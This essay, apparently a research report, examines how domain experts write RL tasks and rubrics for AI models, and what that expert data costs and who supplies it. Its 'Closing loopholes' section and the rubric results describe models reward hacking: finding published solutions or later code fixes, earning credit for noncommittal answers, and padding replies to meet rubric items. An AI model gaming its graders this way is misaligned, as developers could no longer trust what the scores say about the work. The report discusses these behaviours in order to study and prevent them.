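*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of how experts build tasks. It describes a test that Mercor published in January 2026, with 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The 256 contributors averaged 12.9 years of experience and included former McKinsey consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers. Mercor also sells training tasks of the same kind.

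Before writing any tasks, the experts built the setting, which they call a world. A team invented a project based on its members' past work, such as a five-year expansion plan for a wellness company. Team members played partners, analysts or customers and worked on the project for five to ten days, sending emails, doing research and producing spreadsheets and slides. The 33 worlds hold an average of 166 files each. Foody more recently described a legal world, saying that lawyers from top firms write the scenario and a detailed outline of the files, and that models fill in much of the rest.

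An expert then writes a task that a model can complete only by using those files. In one of the shortest tasks, the model has to give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. It has to take the earnings from the annual accounts and the share price from a valuation spreadsheet, and using the market price instead would give the wrong answer. To keep the tasks close to real work, Mercor had surveyed 227 professionals about how they spend their time.

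While drafting, the writers tried their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revised them based on the results. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) recommends the same practice, because the writer can adjust the prompt until it reaches a useful level of difficulty. This favours tasks that those models do badly, which may not be the ones that matter most in the job.

The expert also writes a "gold output", a complete answer in the form the task asks for, and marks it against the rubric. If a perfect answer loses marks, the prompt and the rubric don't match. This check finds inconsistencies, but it can't find an error the expert makes in both the answer and the rubric. The bicarbonate rubric described earlier would pass, because it shares the reference answer's doubtful base deficit.

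### Writing and applying the rubric

A rubric has to work for answers that its writer has never seen. For a slide deck, Foody says, the expert has to think of the ten different decks that might be good and the dozens of mistakes a model could make. Some rubrics include criteria with negative points for these mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that handles both kinds:

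$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for good items met} + \text{points for bad items avoided}}{\text{total points, ignoring minus signs}}$$

Suppose that someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. Answer A is two sentences long. It warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests paracetamol. Answer B covers the same ground in more detail, but ends by saying that ibuprofen is safe as long as the person takes it with food. That is a dangerous mistake, because food does not remove the risk of bleeding. A short invented rubric could mark them like this:

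| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that regular high doses of paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect | 3 | No | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 4 | No | Yes |
| States that ibuprofen is safe if taken with food | −10 | No | Yes |
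| **Score** | | **23/30 = 0.77** | **20/30 = 0.67** |

Answer A earns 13 points for what it includes and 10 for avoiding the mistake. Answer B earns all 20 points for content but none for avoiding the mistake. Without the last criterion, A would score 13 out of 20, or 0.65, and B would score 1.00, so training would favour the dangerous answer. A writer who had never heard a patient say that food makes ibuprofen safe might well leave that criterion out. Oddly, the formula also gives a blank reply 10 points out of 30, because a blank reply makes no mistakes.

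HealthBench, the collection of medical conversations mentioned earlier, uses physicians in this way on a large scale. It pairs 5,000 conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and the grader records only whether a reply meets it. The criteria cover, for example, whether the reply is factually accurate, sends the patient for urgent care when necessary, and follows instructions. The grader is usually a model, so criteria that physicians write once can be used to grade any number of replies.

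Criteria written for one conversation are of little use for another, so every new task needs a new rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as concision and correct information, worked less well than a separate rubric for each question.

The exact weights may matter less than the warfarin example suggests. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on HealthBench questions with a full set of criteria, and it scored 37.2%. The score was 38.8% without the labels that ranked criteria by importance, 37.2% without the items about pitfalls, and 34.9% with only the essential items. However, a model had written these rubrics, and the researchers suspect that its pitfall items were weak because foreseeing the most serious errors often takes human intuition and expertise.

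APEX-Agents, by Vidgen and colleagues, does not weight its criteria. Each task has between one and ten, with an average of about four, and an attempt passes only if it meets them all. Every criterion is a short statement that the marking model can judge true or false on its own. The researchers checked that model, Gemini 3 Flash, against 747 expert judgements. It accepted 208 of the 212 criteria that experts marked as met and 7 of the 535 they marked as failed, which gives a *J* of about 0.97. That is excellent by the standards of the previous section, though nobody had yet trained a model to score well with this grader.

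Rubrics suit work whose requirements an expert can put into words. For poetry and other matters of taste, Foody suggests going back to preference comparisons by people with good taste.

### Review and blind solving

Tasks in APEX-Agents went through several rounds of review by other experts. But a reviewer who reads the gold output beside the prompt can easily agree with the output and may not notice that the prompt leaves out something essential. Vidgen and colleagues therefore had 96 tasks, or 20% of the total, solved from scratch by experts who had neither written nor reviewed them. The solvers found minor problems with the prompt, rubric or supporting information in 10% of these tasks, and the team then made the corresponding corrections across the rest of the set. The solvers took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 hours for the same tasks.

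Blind solving is especially valuable for tasks that no model can do. If every attempt fails, the task may be very hard, or it may be impossible because a file is missing or the rubric has the wrong answer. One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is therefore worrying unless another annotator has solved the task blind. Blind solving takes a second qualified person's time, which is probably why Mercor did it for only a fifth of the tasks.

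### Setting the difficulty

The next step is to run the model on the task many times and measure how often it passes. Several of the 18 people Barber and Denain questioned wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one would drop a task that the model passed around 70% of the time. Foody looks for tasks that a model fails on a single attempt but passes once or twice in 16, or about 6 to 13% of the time.

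By the formula in the previous section, a model with a perfect grader learns about a fiftieth as fast from a task at a pass rate of 2% as at 50%. At Foody's 6 to 13% it learns between a tenth and a third as fast, and at 70% about three quarters as fast. Tasks at the upper limit therefore still work. The limit is probably there because a model that already passes 70% of the time has little left to gain from the task, and the computing could go to a harder one.

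A set of tasks also needs a range of difficulty. One person told Barber and Denain that a good mix might include tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because practising on the easier tasks lets the model start learning from the ones it could not solve at first. Another wanted the tasks to share skills, so that progress on one would help with the next.

The APEX-Agents results show how few tasks are useful for training a given model at any one time. GPT-5.2 attempted every task eight times. It passed at least once on 40.0% of the tasks and all eight times on 11.0%, so its results were mixed on 29.0%. If this had been a training run with pass-or-fail scores, the model would have learned only from that 29%. Kimi K2 Thinking, a weaker open model, had mixed results on about 14%.

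Partial credit makes more of the tasks useful, so Vidgen and colleagues suggest the share of criteria met as a better training signal.

The criteria still have to reward the right things. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) studied a system that retrieves documents before answering. When rewards were sparse, only about 6.5% of groups of attempts produced a useful signal. A finer-grained score based on retrieval measures alone fixed the signal but did not make the system better at its task. Retrieval improved across the board only when the researchers added a rubric derived from a subject-matter expert.

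The tasks in APEX-Agents, which experienced bankers and lawyers wrote to defeat the best models, stayed difficult for less than a year. In January 2026 the best model passed 24.0% of them. By early September Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6% on a revised version, and a later leaderboard from Mercor has Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. Foody expects the replacement tasks to be much longer. He says current agents mostly train on tasks that would take a person less than ten hours, and developers will need some that take 100 or even 1,000.

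### Closing loopholes

A model in training can find ways to get a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain questioned consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. One of them described models that search for a published solution. In coding tasks, a model may look up later versions of the same project, which already contain the fix. One founder said that getting a grader right takes "many many iterations".

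Blind solving is poor at finding such loopholes because an expert who solves a task honestly has no reason to try them. Mercor had to revise its tasks in September 2026, even though they had been through review and blind solving. Mercor (2026) explained that models' methods of solving the tasks had advanced, and that the new version "no longer rewards noncommittal answers". Some of the original grading evidently gave credit for such answers, although a banker who replied that the ratio might be 14 or 17 would not have done the job.

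To find faults earlier, Mercor has the model it wants to improve attempt a task ten times, then scores each attempt with the rubric. People and automated checks then assess whether the scores match the task's purpose. Someone has to read the attempts, which takes more expert time after the rubric is finished.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against rubrics that had not had this treatment, using about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, science questions. The experiment with a weak marking model mentioned in the previous section comes from this study. Its outcome also appeared in HealthBench scores, which were not used in training. These scores rose until step 200, but by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain.

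They also sorted 53,447 cases in which the marker had given credit that three stronger models all rejected. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the marker gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. A strong marker made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. Rubric writers can probably prevent some of these errors by splitting compound criteria and stating exactly what an answer must include.

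Better marking solved only part of the problem. Three leading models compared a model's answers before and after medical training with the strong marker. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but the original model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers became more complete by 1.07 points but less concise by 2.91 and less accurate by 0.85.

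The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they contain. Such items carried 90.2% of the weight, while items about avoiding errors or checking truth carried 8.6%. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains" items to 42.5%, but did slightly worse on the others. It behaved like Answer B in the warfarin example when the last criterion is missing. Even safety items can encourage padding. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy an item about consulting a healthcare provider by adding a stock disclaimer.

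An automated process wrote these training rubrics, so the study doesn't directly test what experts write. But physicians' rubrics have a similar, weaker imbalance. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight rewards the presence of something, and 22.5% concerns errors or things to avoid. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench, they found a similar split between judges with the rubric and judges without it. Anyone would find it easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer could be wrong. The judges in this study were also all models, and a panel of physicians might have valued completeness more.

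Developers can also make a flawed rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that randomly leaves out some criteria at every training step, so the model never trains against the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor*'s own approach is to find and repair defects before training starts.

### What training on expert tasks has achieved

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI (2026) tested whether this work improves a model in *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*. They built a simulated customer-support organisation with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools, and experts wrote rubrics for the tasks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer than 30% of the tasks when they had to meet every rubric criterion. The researchers then trained GLM 4.6, an open model, for one pass through the training tasks. Its pass rate on unseen tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

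Mercor reports gains of a similar size from fairly small numbers of tasks. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) found that fewer than 1,000 expert tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents. A month later, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) reported that a version of GLM 4.7 reached 26.6% in corporate law with almost 2,000 tasks. Foody has since said it started at 4.7%. In September, Mercor (2026) raised a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 16.11% to 27.29% with 1,928 tasks.

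These companies sell the tasks, and they mostly measured the results on tests they had built the same way. Part of the improvement may come from learning the conventions of such tests, such as how the files are organised or how exact an answer has to be. Foody says the corporate-law model also did better on OpenAI's GDPval test, and that improvement would be harder to explain this way.

The larger gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments compared tasks made by experts with tasks on the same work made by generalists or a capable model. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn professional work from one or two thousand carefully made tasks, but they don't measure how much of the gain came from the experts' knowledge and how much from reviewing, testing and repair that any careful team could have done.

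## What expert feedback costs, and how that compares with computing

Experts cost developers several times as much per hour as generalist annotators. Data Annotation Tech, the subsidiary through which Surge AI pays its contractors, advertised starting pay of $20 an hour in 2025, according to TBPN Digest (2025). That is ten times what some early image labellers earned. Experts who work through Mercor average more than $85 an hour, according to disclosures cited in Sacra's investor profile *Mercor*. Some make as much as $1,000, according to the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The $85 average covers cooks and osteopaths as well as doctors and lawyers. These figures come from different companies at different dates, so they show the gap between kinds of worker better than they show how pay has changed since 2024.

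An expert can be the cheaper grader despite the higher wage. In the earlier example of how *J* works, about eight answers graded by the expert were as informative as about 700 graded by the non-expert. If both take the same time per answer, getting that information from an expert at $85 an hour costs about a twentieth as much as getting it from a non-expert at $20, and even an expert at $1,000 an hour would cost less. This advantage depends entirely on the gap in *J*, so there is no benefit in paying the higher wage for checking arithmetic, which both do about equally well.

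### From an hour's pay to the price of a task

According to Sacra, Mercor pays its contractors 60 to 70% of what customers spend and keeps the rest for operating costs and profit. An hour that earns the expert $85 therefore costs the developer about $120 to $140.

Developers often buy finished tasks instead of paying by the hour. Several people Barber and Denain questioned said an RL task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One founder called $20,000 rare but possible, and prices that high come up for especially complex software engineering. At $130 an hour, $200 buys about an hour and a half of an expert's time, $2,000 about 15 hours, and $20,000 roughly four working weeks.

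An hour and a half is very little time for the process described in the previous section. The experts who solved Mercor's tasks blind took 1.37 hours on average, which would cost about $180 at the same rate, not including the time to write the task, its rubric and its reference answer. A $200 task was probably made without some of those steps, by lower-paid workers, or through a partly automated process. Mercor used 1,928 tasks in September to train Qwen3.5-397B. At the quoted prices, that many tasks would cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million.

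The simulated application in which the model attempts the tasks costs extra. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a copy of a website typically costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, every hundred copies cost about $2 million. One person told Barber and Denain that a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack costs around $300,000.

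A developer pays for the copy once and can reuse it for later models. A single copied application may support hundreds of tasks, so the cost per task can be modest. Spread over 300 tasks, a $20,000 website copy adds about $67 to each, while a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,000. Coding tasks often each have their own environment, but setting one up is relatively cheap. Buying a low-priced copy can waste money. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain about the many website copies that are too buggy to use for training.

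Much of the money spent on environments doesn't go to domain experts. Kourabi and Patel describe companies that hire overseas developers to copy the look of sites such as DoorDash. Domain experts work on the tasks and the grading.

Contracts cover many tasks and often include the environments. One researcher told Barber and Denain about contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said contracts often reach seven figures or more per quarter. At $1,000 a task, the smaller contracts would buy 300 to 500 tasks.

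Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. That multiple makes sense if the seller could otherwise sell the same task to four or five labs. Exclusivity keeps the buyer's competitors from training on the same material. Barber and Denain don't say whether their task prices are for exclusive or non-exclusive deals. If $1,000 is a non-exclusive price, the same task would cost $4,000 to $5,000 under an exclusive contract.

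Some prices may be artificially low. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies so that competition will push prices down. They also think a lively market attracts investors who cover part of the cost. In their view, OpenAI buys from fewer companies but is building its own team to avoid paying vendors' margins. In-house work would save only those margins, since the pay would still have to be enough to attract experts.

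### What developers spend in total

Developers rarely publish what they spend on human data, so vendors' revenue is the best available proxy. In 2024, Surge took in more than $1 billion and Scale AI reported $870 million, according to Reuters (Vinn and Hu, 2025). Financial documents seen by The Information show that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025.

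| Vendor | Period | Revenue | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Company figure, via Vinn and Hu |
| Surge AI | 2024 | More than $1 billion | Vinn and Hu |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $360 million | Calculated from the documents seen by The Information |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | Documents seen by The Information |
| Mercor | October 2026, annualized | $3 billion | Sacra's estimate |

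Mercor's figures are gross revenue, which includes the money it passes on to contractors. Contractors would have received about $370 million to $430 million of the $614 million. Gross revenue is the right figure for estimating customer spending, but it greatly overstates what Mercor keeps. Surge also pays its contractors out of what it charges, and TBPN Digest describes its margin as opaque.

The annualized figure needs care too. It is what a company would take in over a year at its current rate, which can be far more than it has received if it is growing this fast. Sacra puts Mercor's annualized revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025, about twice its revenue for that year. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that Mercor's chief executive said annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June 2026. At that point, the company had taken in $614 million since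 January.

Even figures for past years vary. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, much higher than the company's own figure. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that Surge reached $1.2 billion in annualized revenue in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel thought it was closer to $1 billion at the start of 2026.

The broadest estimate is in Will Depue's 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, which argues for far more data collection and forecasts spending of over $100 billion a year by 2030. Depue puts the current total across vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, without a breakdown. When he wrote, Mercor was rumoured to be taking in about $2 billion a year. If Surge took in another $1 billion or so, the remaining $4 billion would have to come from Scale, Turing, Handshake and many smaller companies. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 environment startups, but most have fewer than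 20 employees. Depue's total is possible but may be high, though it excludes what labs spend on their own data teams, such as xAI's tutors.

There is less information about individual developers. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says the documents put the cost of acquiring training data at $500 million for one year and forecast that it would fall. These figures are hard to reconcile with Kourabi and Patel's view that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic does. The documents may be out of date or define training data more narrowly, and Anthropic may not have spent the full $1 billion.

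Investors expect spending to grow. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double that of October 2025. The new valuation is nearly seven times Mercor's annualized gross revenue and about 17 to 22 times what would remain after paying contractors. Advisor Perspectives gives Surge's 2025 valuation as $25 billion and Turing's as $2.2 billion. Snorkel AI reached $3.5 billion in September 2026, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. These valuations reflect expected future sales and aren't part of what feedback costs now.

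### Does labelling cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They divided the total revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, by the total reported computing costs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.

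The labelling total includes everything these companies sold in the year, to any customer and for any purpose, but the computing total includes only the final training run that produced each released model. It excludes the many experiments developers run beforehand and the models they never release. Zhu and Kang acknowledge this, describing their computing figures as marginal costs that exclude earlier research and data centre construction. But the title of their article is about the cost of training frontier models, and developers cannot train those models without the earlier work.

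The omission is large enough to reverse the result. Surge and Scale together took in about $1.9 billion in 2024. If Zhu and Kang used similar figures, a ratio of 3.1 implies that all the final runs cost only about $600 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development that year, combining a reported $3 billion for training with an estimated $2 billion for research. Even if OpenAI had been both vendors' only customer, labelling would have cost it less than two-fifths of that $5 billion.

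A final training run can cost little compared with a developer's overall research computing, even for an unusually large model like GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run probably used 40,000 to 100,000 processors for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per processor-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million, less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

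Zhu and Kang's comparison is more useful for a team that starts with an existing model and a method that already works. In their first example, training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns plain-language questions into database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 examples. At $100 per example, the data would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. In their second, MiniMax-M1 took about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples. At the same price per example, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing.

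The $100 price is an assumption, though, and Zhu and Kang say it applies to MiniMax-M1 only if people, rather than another model, labelled the data. They note that even if the price were ten times too high, data would still cost about 3 and 17 times as much as computing for the two models. That calculation doesn't cover the possibility that a program or a model produced most of the training examples for almost nothing. The two cases are good evidence that expert data would take up most of the budget of a small project that had to buy all of it, but they aren't evidence of what either team paid.

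Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure cannot describe the growth of total spending. If the 2024 total was about $1.9 billion, the 2023 total would have been about $22 million. But Weinberg's *Scale AI’s Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half* reports that Scale's sales nearly quadrupled to almost $400 million, apparently in the first half of 2024, so Scale alone must have sold about $100 million in the first half of 2023.

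Zhu and Kang acknowledge that Mercor largely drove the figure and don't expect such growth to continue. Mercor's gross revenue in 2024 was just $10 million (Hornstein, *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*), about half a percent of what Surge and Scale took in. A company that small can determine the result only if the calculation gives it far more weight than its share of sales, as an average of growth rates would. For example, if one vendor grows from $1 million to $100 million and another from $400 million to $800 million, total spending rises about 2.2-fold, but the average of the two growth rates is 51-fold.

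Some of Mercor's growth may also have been counted in the wrong year. Zhu and Kang cite a reported rise in its annualized revenue from $1 million to $100 million, but Sacra puts that revenue at only $34.6 million at the end of 2024. Scale's near-quadrupling is probably a better indication of how fast the market was growing.

Computing budgets have since become much larger. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. A newer forecast, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, puts the company's spending on model training at $32 billion in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. The two forecasts may define training differently. If Depue's estimate is right, all vendors together take in about a fifth to two-fifths of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on this computing in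 2026.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). The vendors' combined annual revenue would pay for about nine weeks at that rate. But this total includes the cost of running models for customers as well as training them. In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI. If the split was the same in the third quarter of 2026, about $6 billion went to training. The true figure may be lower, since a company with more customers probably spends a larger share on serving them.

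Judging by these numbers, the largest developers seem to spend several times as much on research computing as on outside human data. Even if vendors took in twice what Depue estimates, and all of it came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies would still spend more on computing for training than on that data.

It is harder to tell whether data's share is growing. You finds that Anthropic's computing costs are rising about fourfold per year. Mercor's annualized revenue also rose about fourfold in the first ten months of 2026, but some of that may be business it won from other vendors. Kourabi and Patel report that several labs largely stopped using Scale after Meta absorbed most of it in 2025, and those labs may have moved some of their spending to Mercor.

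### Why costly computing can justify costly tasks

Computing takes most of the money, but its cost may be a reason to pay experts more. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that developers should spend thousands of dollars on each task because they will spend thousands more training on it. All three writers work at Mechanize, which sells RL environments.

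Their calculation starts from the length of an attempt. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and an attempt at a demanding task took about 100,000 of them in August 2025. Because attempts were becoming about five times longer each year, Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 tokens a year later. They price these at $15 per million, which is what xAI charged customers for text from its Grok 4 model. One attempt then costs $7.50. With 64 attempts at each task, the number they take from the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the total is

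$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

per task in a single training run. Developers use the same task in several experimental and final runs. Assuming five uses, Erdil and colleagues arrive at $2,400 over the task's lifetime. At the shorter length of 2025, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five, which is why they considered it inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task even then.

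The computing costs the same whether the task is good or bad. Suppose one supplier sells tasks for $100 each, but half are faulty and teach the model nothing. Another charges $1,000 each, and nine in ten of its tasks work. Going by purchase price alone, each working task costs $200 from the cheap supplier and about $1,110 from the expensive one. With $2,400 of computing added for every task, each working task costs $5,000 from the cheap supplier and about $3,780 from the expensive one.

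That advantage disappears if the developer can recognise faulty tasks early. If it drops each one after a single run, working tasks cost about $3,080 from the cheap supplier and about $3,560 from the expensive one. The expensive supplier's advantage therefore depends on what is wrong with the cheap tasks. An impossible task is easy to find because every attempt fails, but a task whose grader accepts a plausible wrong answer produces a mix of scores that looks normal, so it may stay in use for all five runs. Expert review is most valuable for catching faults of that second kind, and the calculation leaves out the harm they do to the model.

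The $2,400 is uncertain. The price xAI charges customers is the right measure if the developer could have sold the same computing to someone else, as Erdil and colleagues assume. A developer with spare capacity would give up less revenue. The number of attempts matters just as much. With eight attempts per task, as in the medical training described earlier, the lifetime cost falls from $2,400 to $300, and paying thousands of dollars for the task becomes much harder to justify.

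A high computing cost also doesn't mean that a good task has to be expensive. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $1,000 each, the tasks would have cost nearly $25 million. Programmers had already written the code and, usually, the tests, so nobody had to pay experts to do it again. There is no comparable public collection of already graded work by bankers or physicians, so Mechanize's argument is stronger for those fields.

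Mechanize would benefit if developers took its advice, and its article ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. It predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain's later interviews found most prices still between $200 and $2,000, so prices had risen only part of the way to that level by then. At those prices, a task costs between 8% and 83% of what Mechanize expects a developer to spend on computing for it.

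## How many qualified people there are, and what limits their use

Paying more for a task helps only if a qualified person is available to create it. That person has to know the subject, want the work at the pay offered, and be able to show both knowledge and effort. Someone else has to manage the work. Each of these requirements reduces the number of people available, so those who end up working can be a small fraction of those who know the subject.

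### People who know the subject

US universities awarded 58,131 research doctorates in 2024, according to *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). But a hard training task may need someone from a single subfield, where the numbers are much smaller.

| Broad field | Doctorates, 2024 | A narrow field within it | Doctorates, 2024 |
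|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 9,797 | Virology | 91 |
| Physical sciences | 5,367 | Elementary particle physics | 163 |
| Humanities | 3,305 | Creative writing | 89 |
| Computer and information sciences | 2,595 | Artificial intelligence | 295 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 2,004 | Algebra and number theory | 79 |
| Business | 1,356 | Accounting | 150 |

The counts for narrow fields are probably too low, because some specialists appear under a general label. Another 728 people received doctorates in "mathematics, general", and some of them must be number theorists.

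The number of people who already have a doctorate matters more than the number who get one each year. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate* gives totals for every fifth year from 1994 to 2024. Interpolating between those years gives about 1.5 million doctorates over the three decades, though some of those people have since retired, died or left the country. The yearly number rose by 42% over the period, or about 1.2% a year. It more than tripled in computer and information sciences and fell slightly in history. A doctorate takes years, so universities can't respond quickly to demand from data vendors. In the short run, supply grows only if more of the existing experts take the work or they work longer hours.

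These figures leave out most doctors and lawyers, because NCSES doesn't count degrees that mainly prepare people to practise a profession. The US had 1,044,078 active physicians in 2025, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Key Findings* (2026). The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025) found slightly more people with an active licence: 1,082,187, up 27% from 2010. Medical specialties can be as small as academic ones. *What specialty has the highest caseload?*, from Becker's ASC, lists 6,420 rheumatologists and 5,009 allergy and immunology specialists, using 2021 figures.

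These counts cover only the US, but Mercor told Fortune (2026) that 80% of the 30,000 contractors it hired in 2025 were there.

### People who want the work

A poor job market makes more experts available. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of underemployed writers, professionals coping with layoffs, people adding a side job to a full-time one, and new graduates with advanced degrees. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of new doctorate holders with a definite job fell in every broad field of science and engineering, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. It fell 6 percentage points in the physical sciences and in mathematics and statistics.

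Several of the more than 30 training-data workers Josh Dzieza interviewed for a 2026 feature in The Verge had lost work to AI (presented in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). Much of Katya's field, content marketing, was automated. Chris wrote episodes for a television programme until its producers started drafting them with ChatGPT. Ernest taught online until his employer replaced him with a chatbot. If their experience is typical, experts are easiest to recruit in fields where models can already do much of the job and where developers may soon need less help.

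By contrast, about 87% of active US physicians treat patients directly, so most would have to fit the work around a demanding job. Radiologists can earn up to $375 an hour through Mercor, compared with an average of $95, according to a Financial Times profile summarised by Ben's Bites. Part of that gap reflects what radiologists earn elsewhere.

Immigration rules may prevent some willing experts from doing this work. In 2024, holders of temporary visas earned 61% of US doctorates in computer and information sciences, 54% in engineering and 51% in mathematics and statistics. US visas often restrict whom a holder can work for, which makes casual contract work difficult for graduates who stay in the country.

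### Vendors' networks and the people at work

When Mercor announced its new funding in November 2026, Foody wrote of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. Mercor says on its website that it pays out a total of $4 million a day. Split among five million people, that would be about 80 cents a day each, so they can't all be getting paid at the same time.

Most of the five million cannot be American doctors or holders of American doctorates, because the figure is about twice the combined number of US research doctorates awarded since 1994 and active US physicians. It probably includes everyone who has signed up, from a very wide range of occupations. Vendors also use the word "expert" broadly. Dzieza found an advertisement for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

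Other vendors also publish totals that don't show how many people are working. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to Dzieza, and Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) reports 900,000 workers on Scale's training platform, Outlier. Vinn and Hu reported in 2025 that Surge had contracted with more than a million people.

Mercor has released enough information for a rough estimate of how much its contractors work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day. Taken literally, that would mean all 30,000 work every day and earn an average of about $133, equivalent to about an hour and a half at $85 an hour.

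But the 30,000 is almost certainly a weekly count. In *When you go from $2 million a month*, an article on Mercor's engineering blog, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) report "more than 30,000 weekly active contractors". They also report total payments of over $2 million a day and over $14 million a week, so the daily figure is an average over seven days. If the same is true of the $4 million a day, it comes to $28 million a week, or $933 per active contractor, which pays for about 11 hours of work.

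| Date | Paid per day | Paid per week | Per contractor per week, if 30,000 | Hours at $85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.5 million | $10.5 million | $350 | 4 |
| May 2026 | $2 million | $14 million | $467 | 5 to 6 |
| August 2026 | $4 million | $28 million | $933 | 11 |

Newscontroller's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI* (2025) is the source for the October payments and puts the number of contractors at over 30,000. Total daily pay then rose to 2.7 times its October level, while the published headcount stayed the same. Either the average contractor now works much longer hours, or Mercor has kept quoting an old number that is still technically true. If earnings per person had stayed at the October level, $28 million a week would pay for 80,000 people. The real number is probably between 30,000 and 80,000.

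The payment figures look reliable because they fit Mercor's revenue. Contractors' share of its $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2.0 million to $2.4 million a day, close to what Brazeal and Shimozawa report. Contractor payments of $4 million a day imply yearly revenue of $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion, and Mercor's chief executive said in June that yearly revenue had passed $2 billion.

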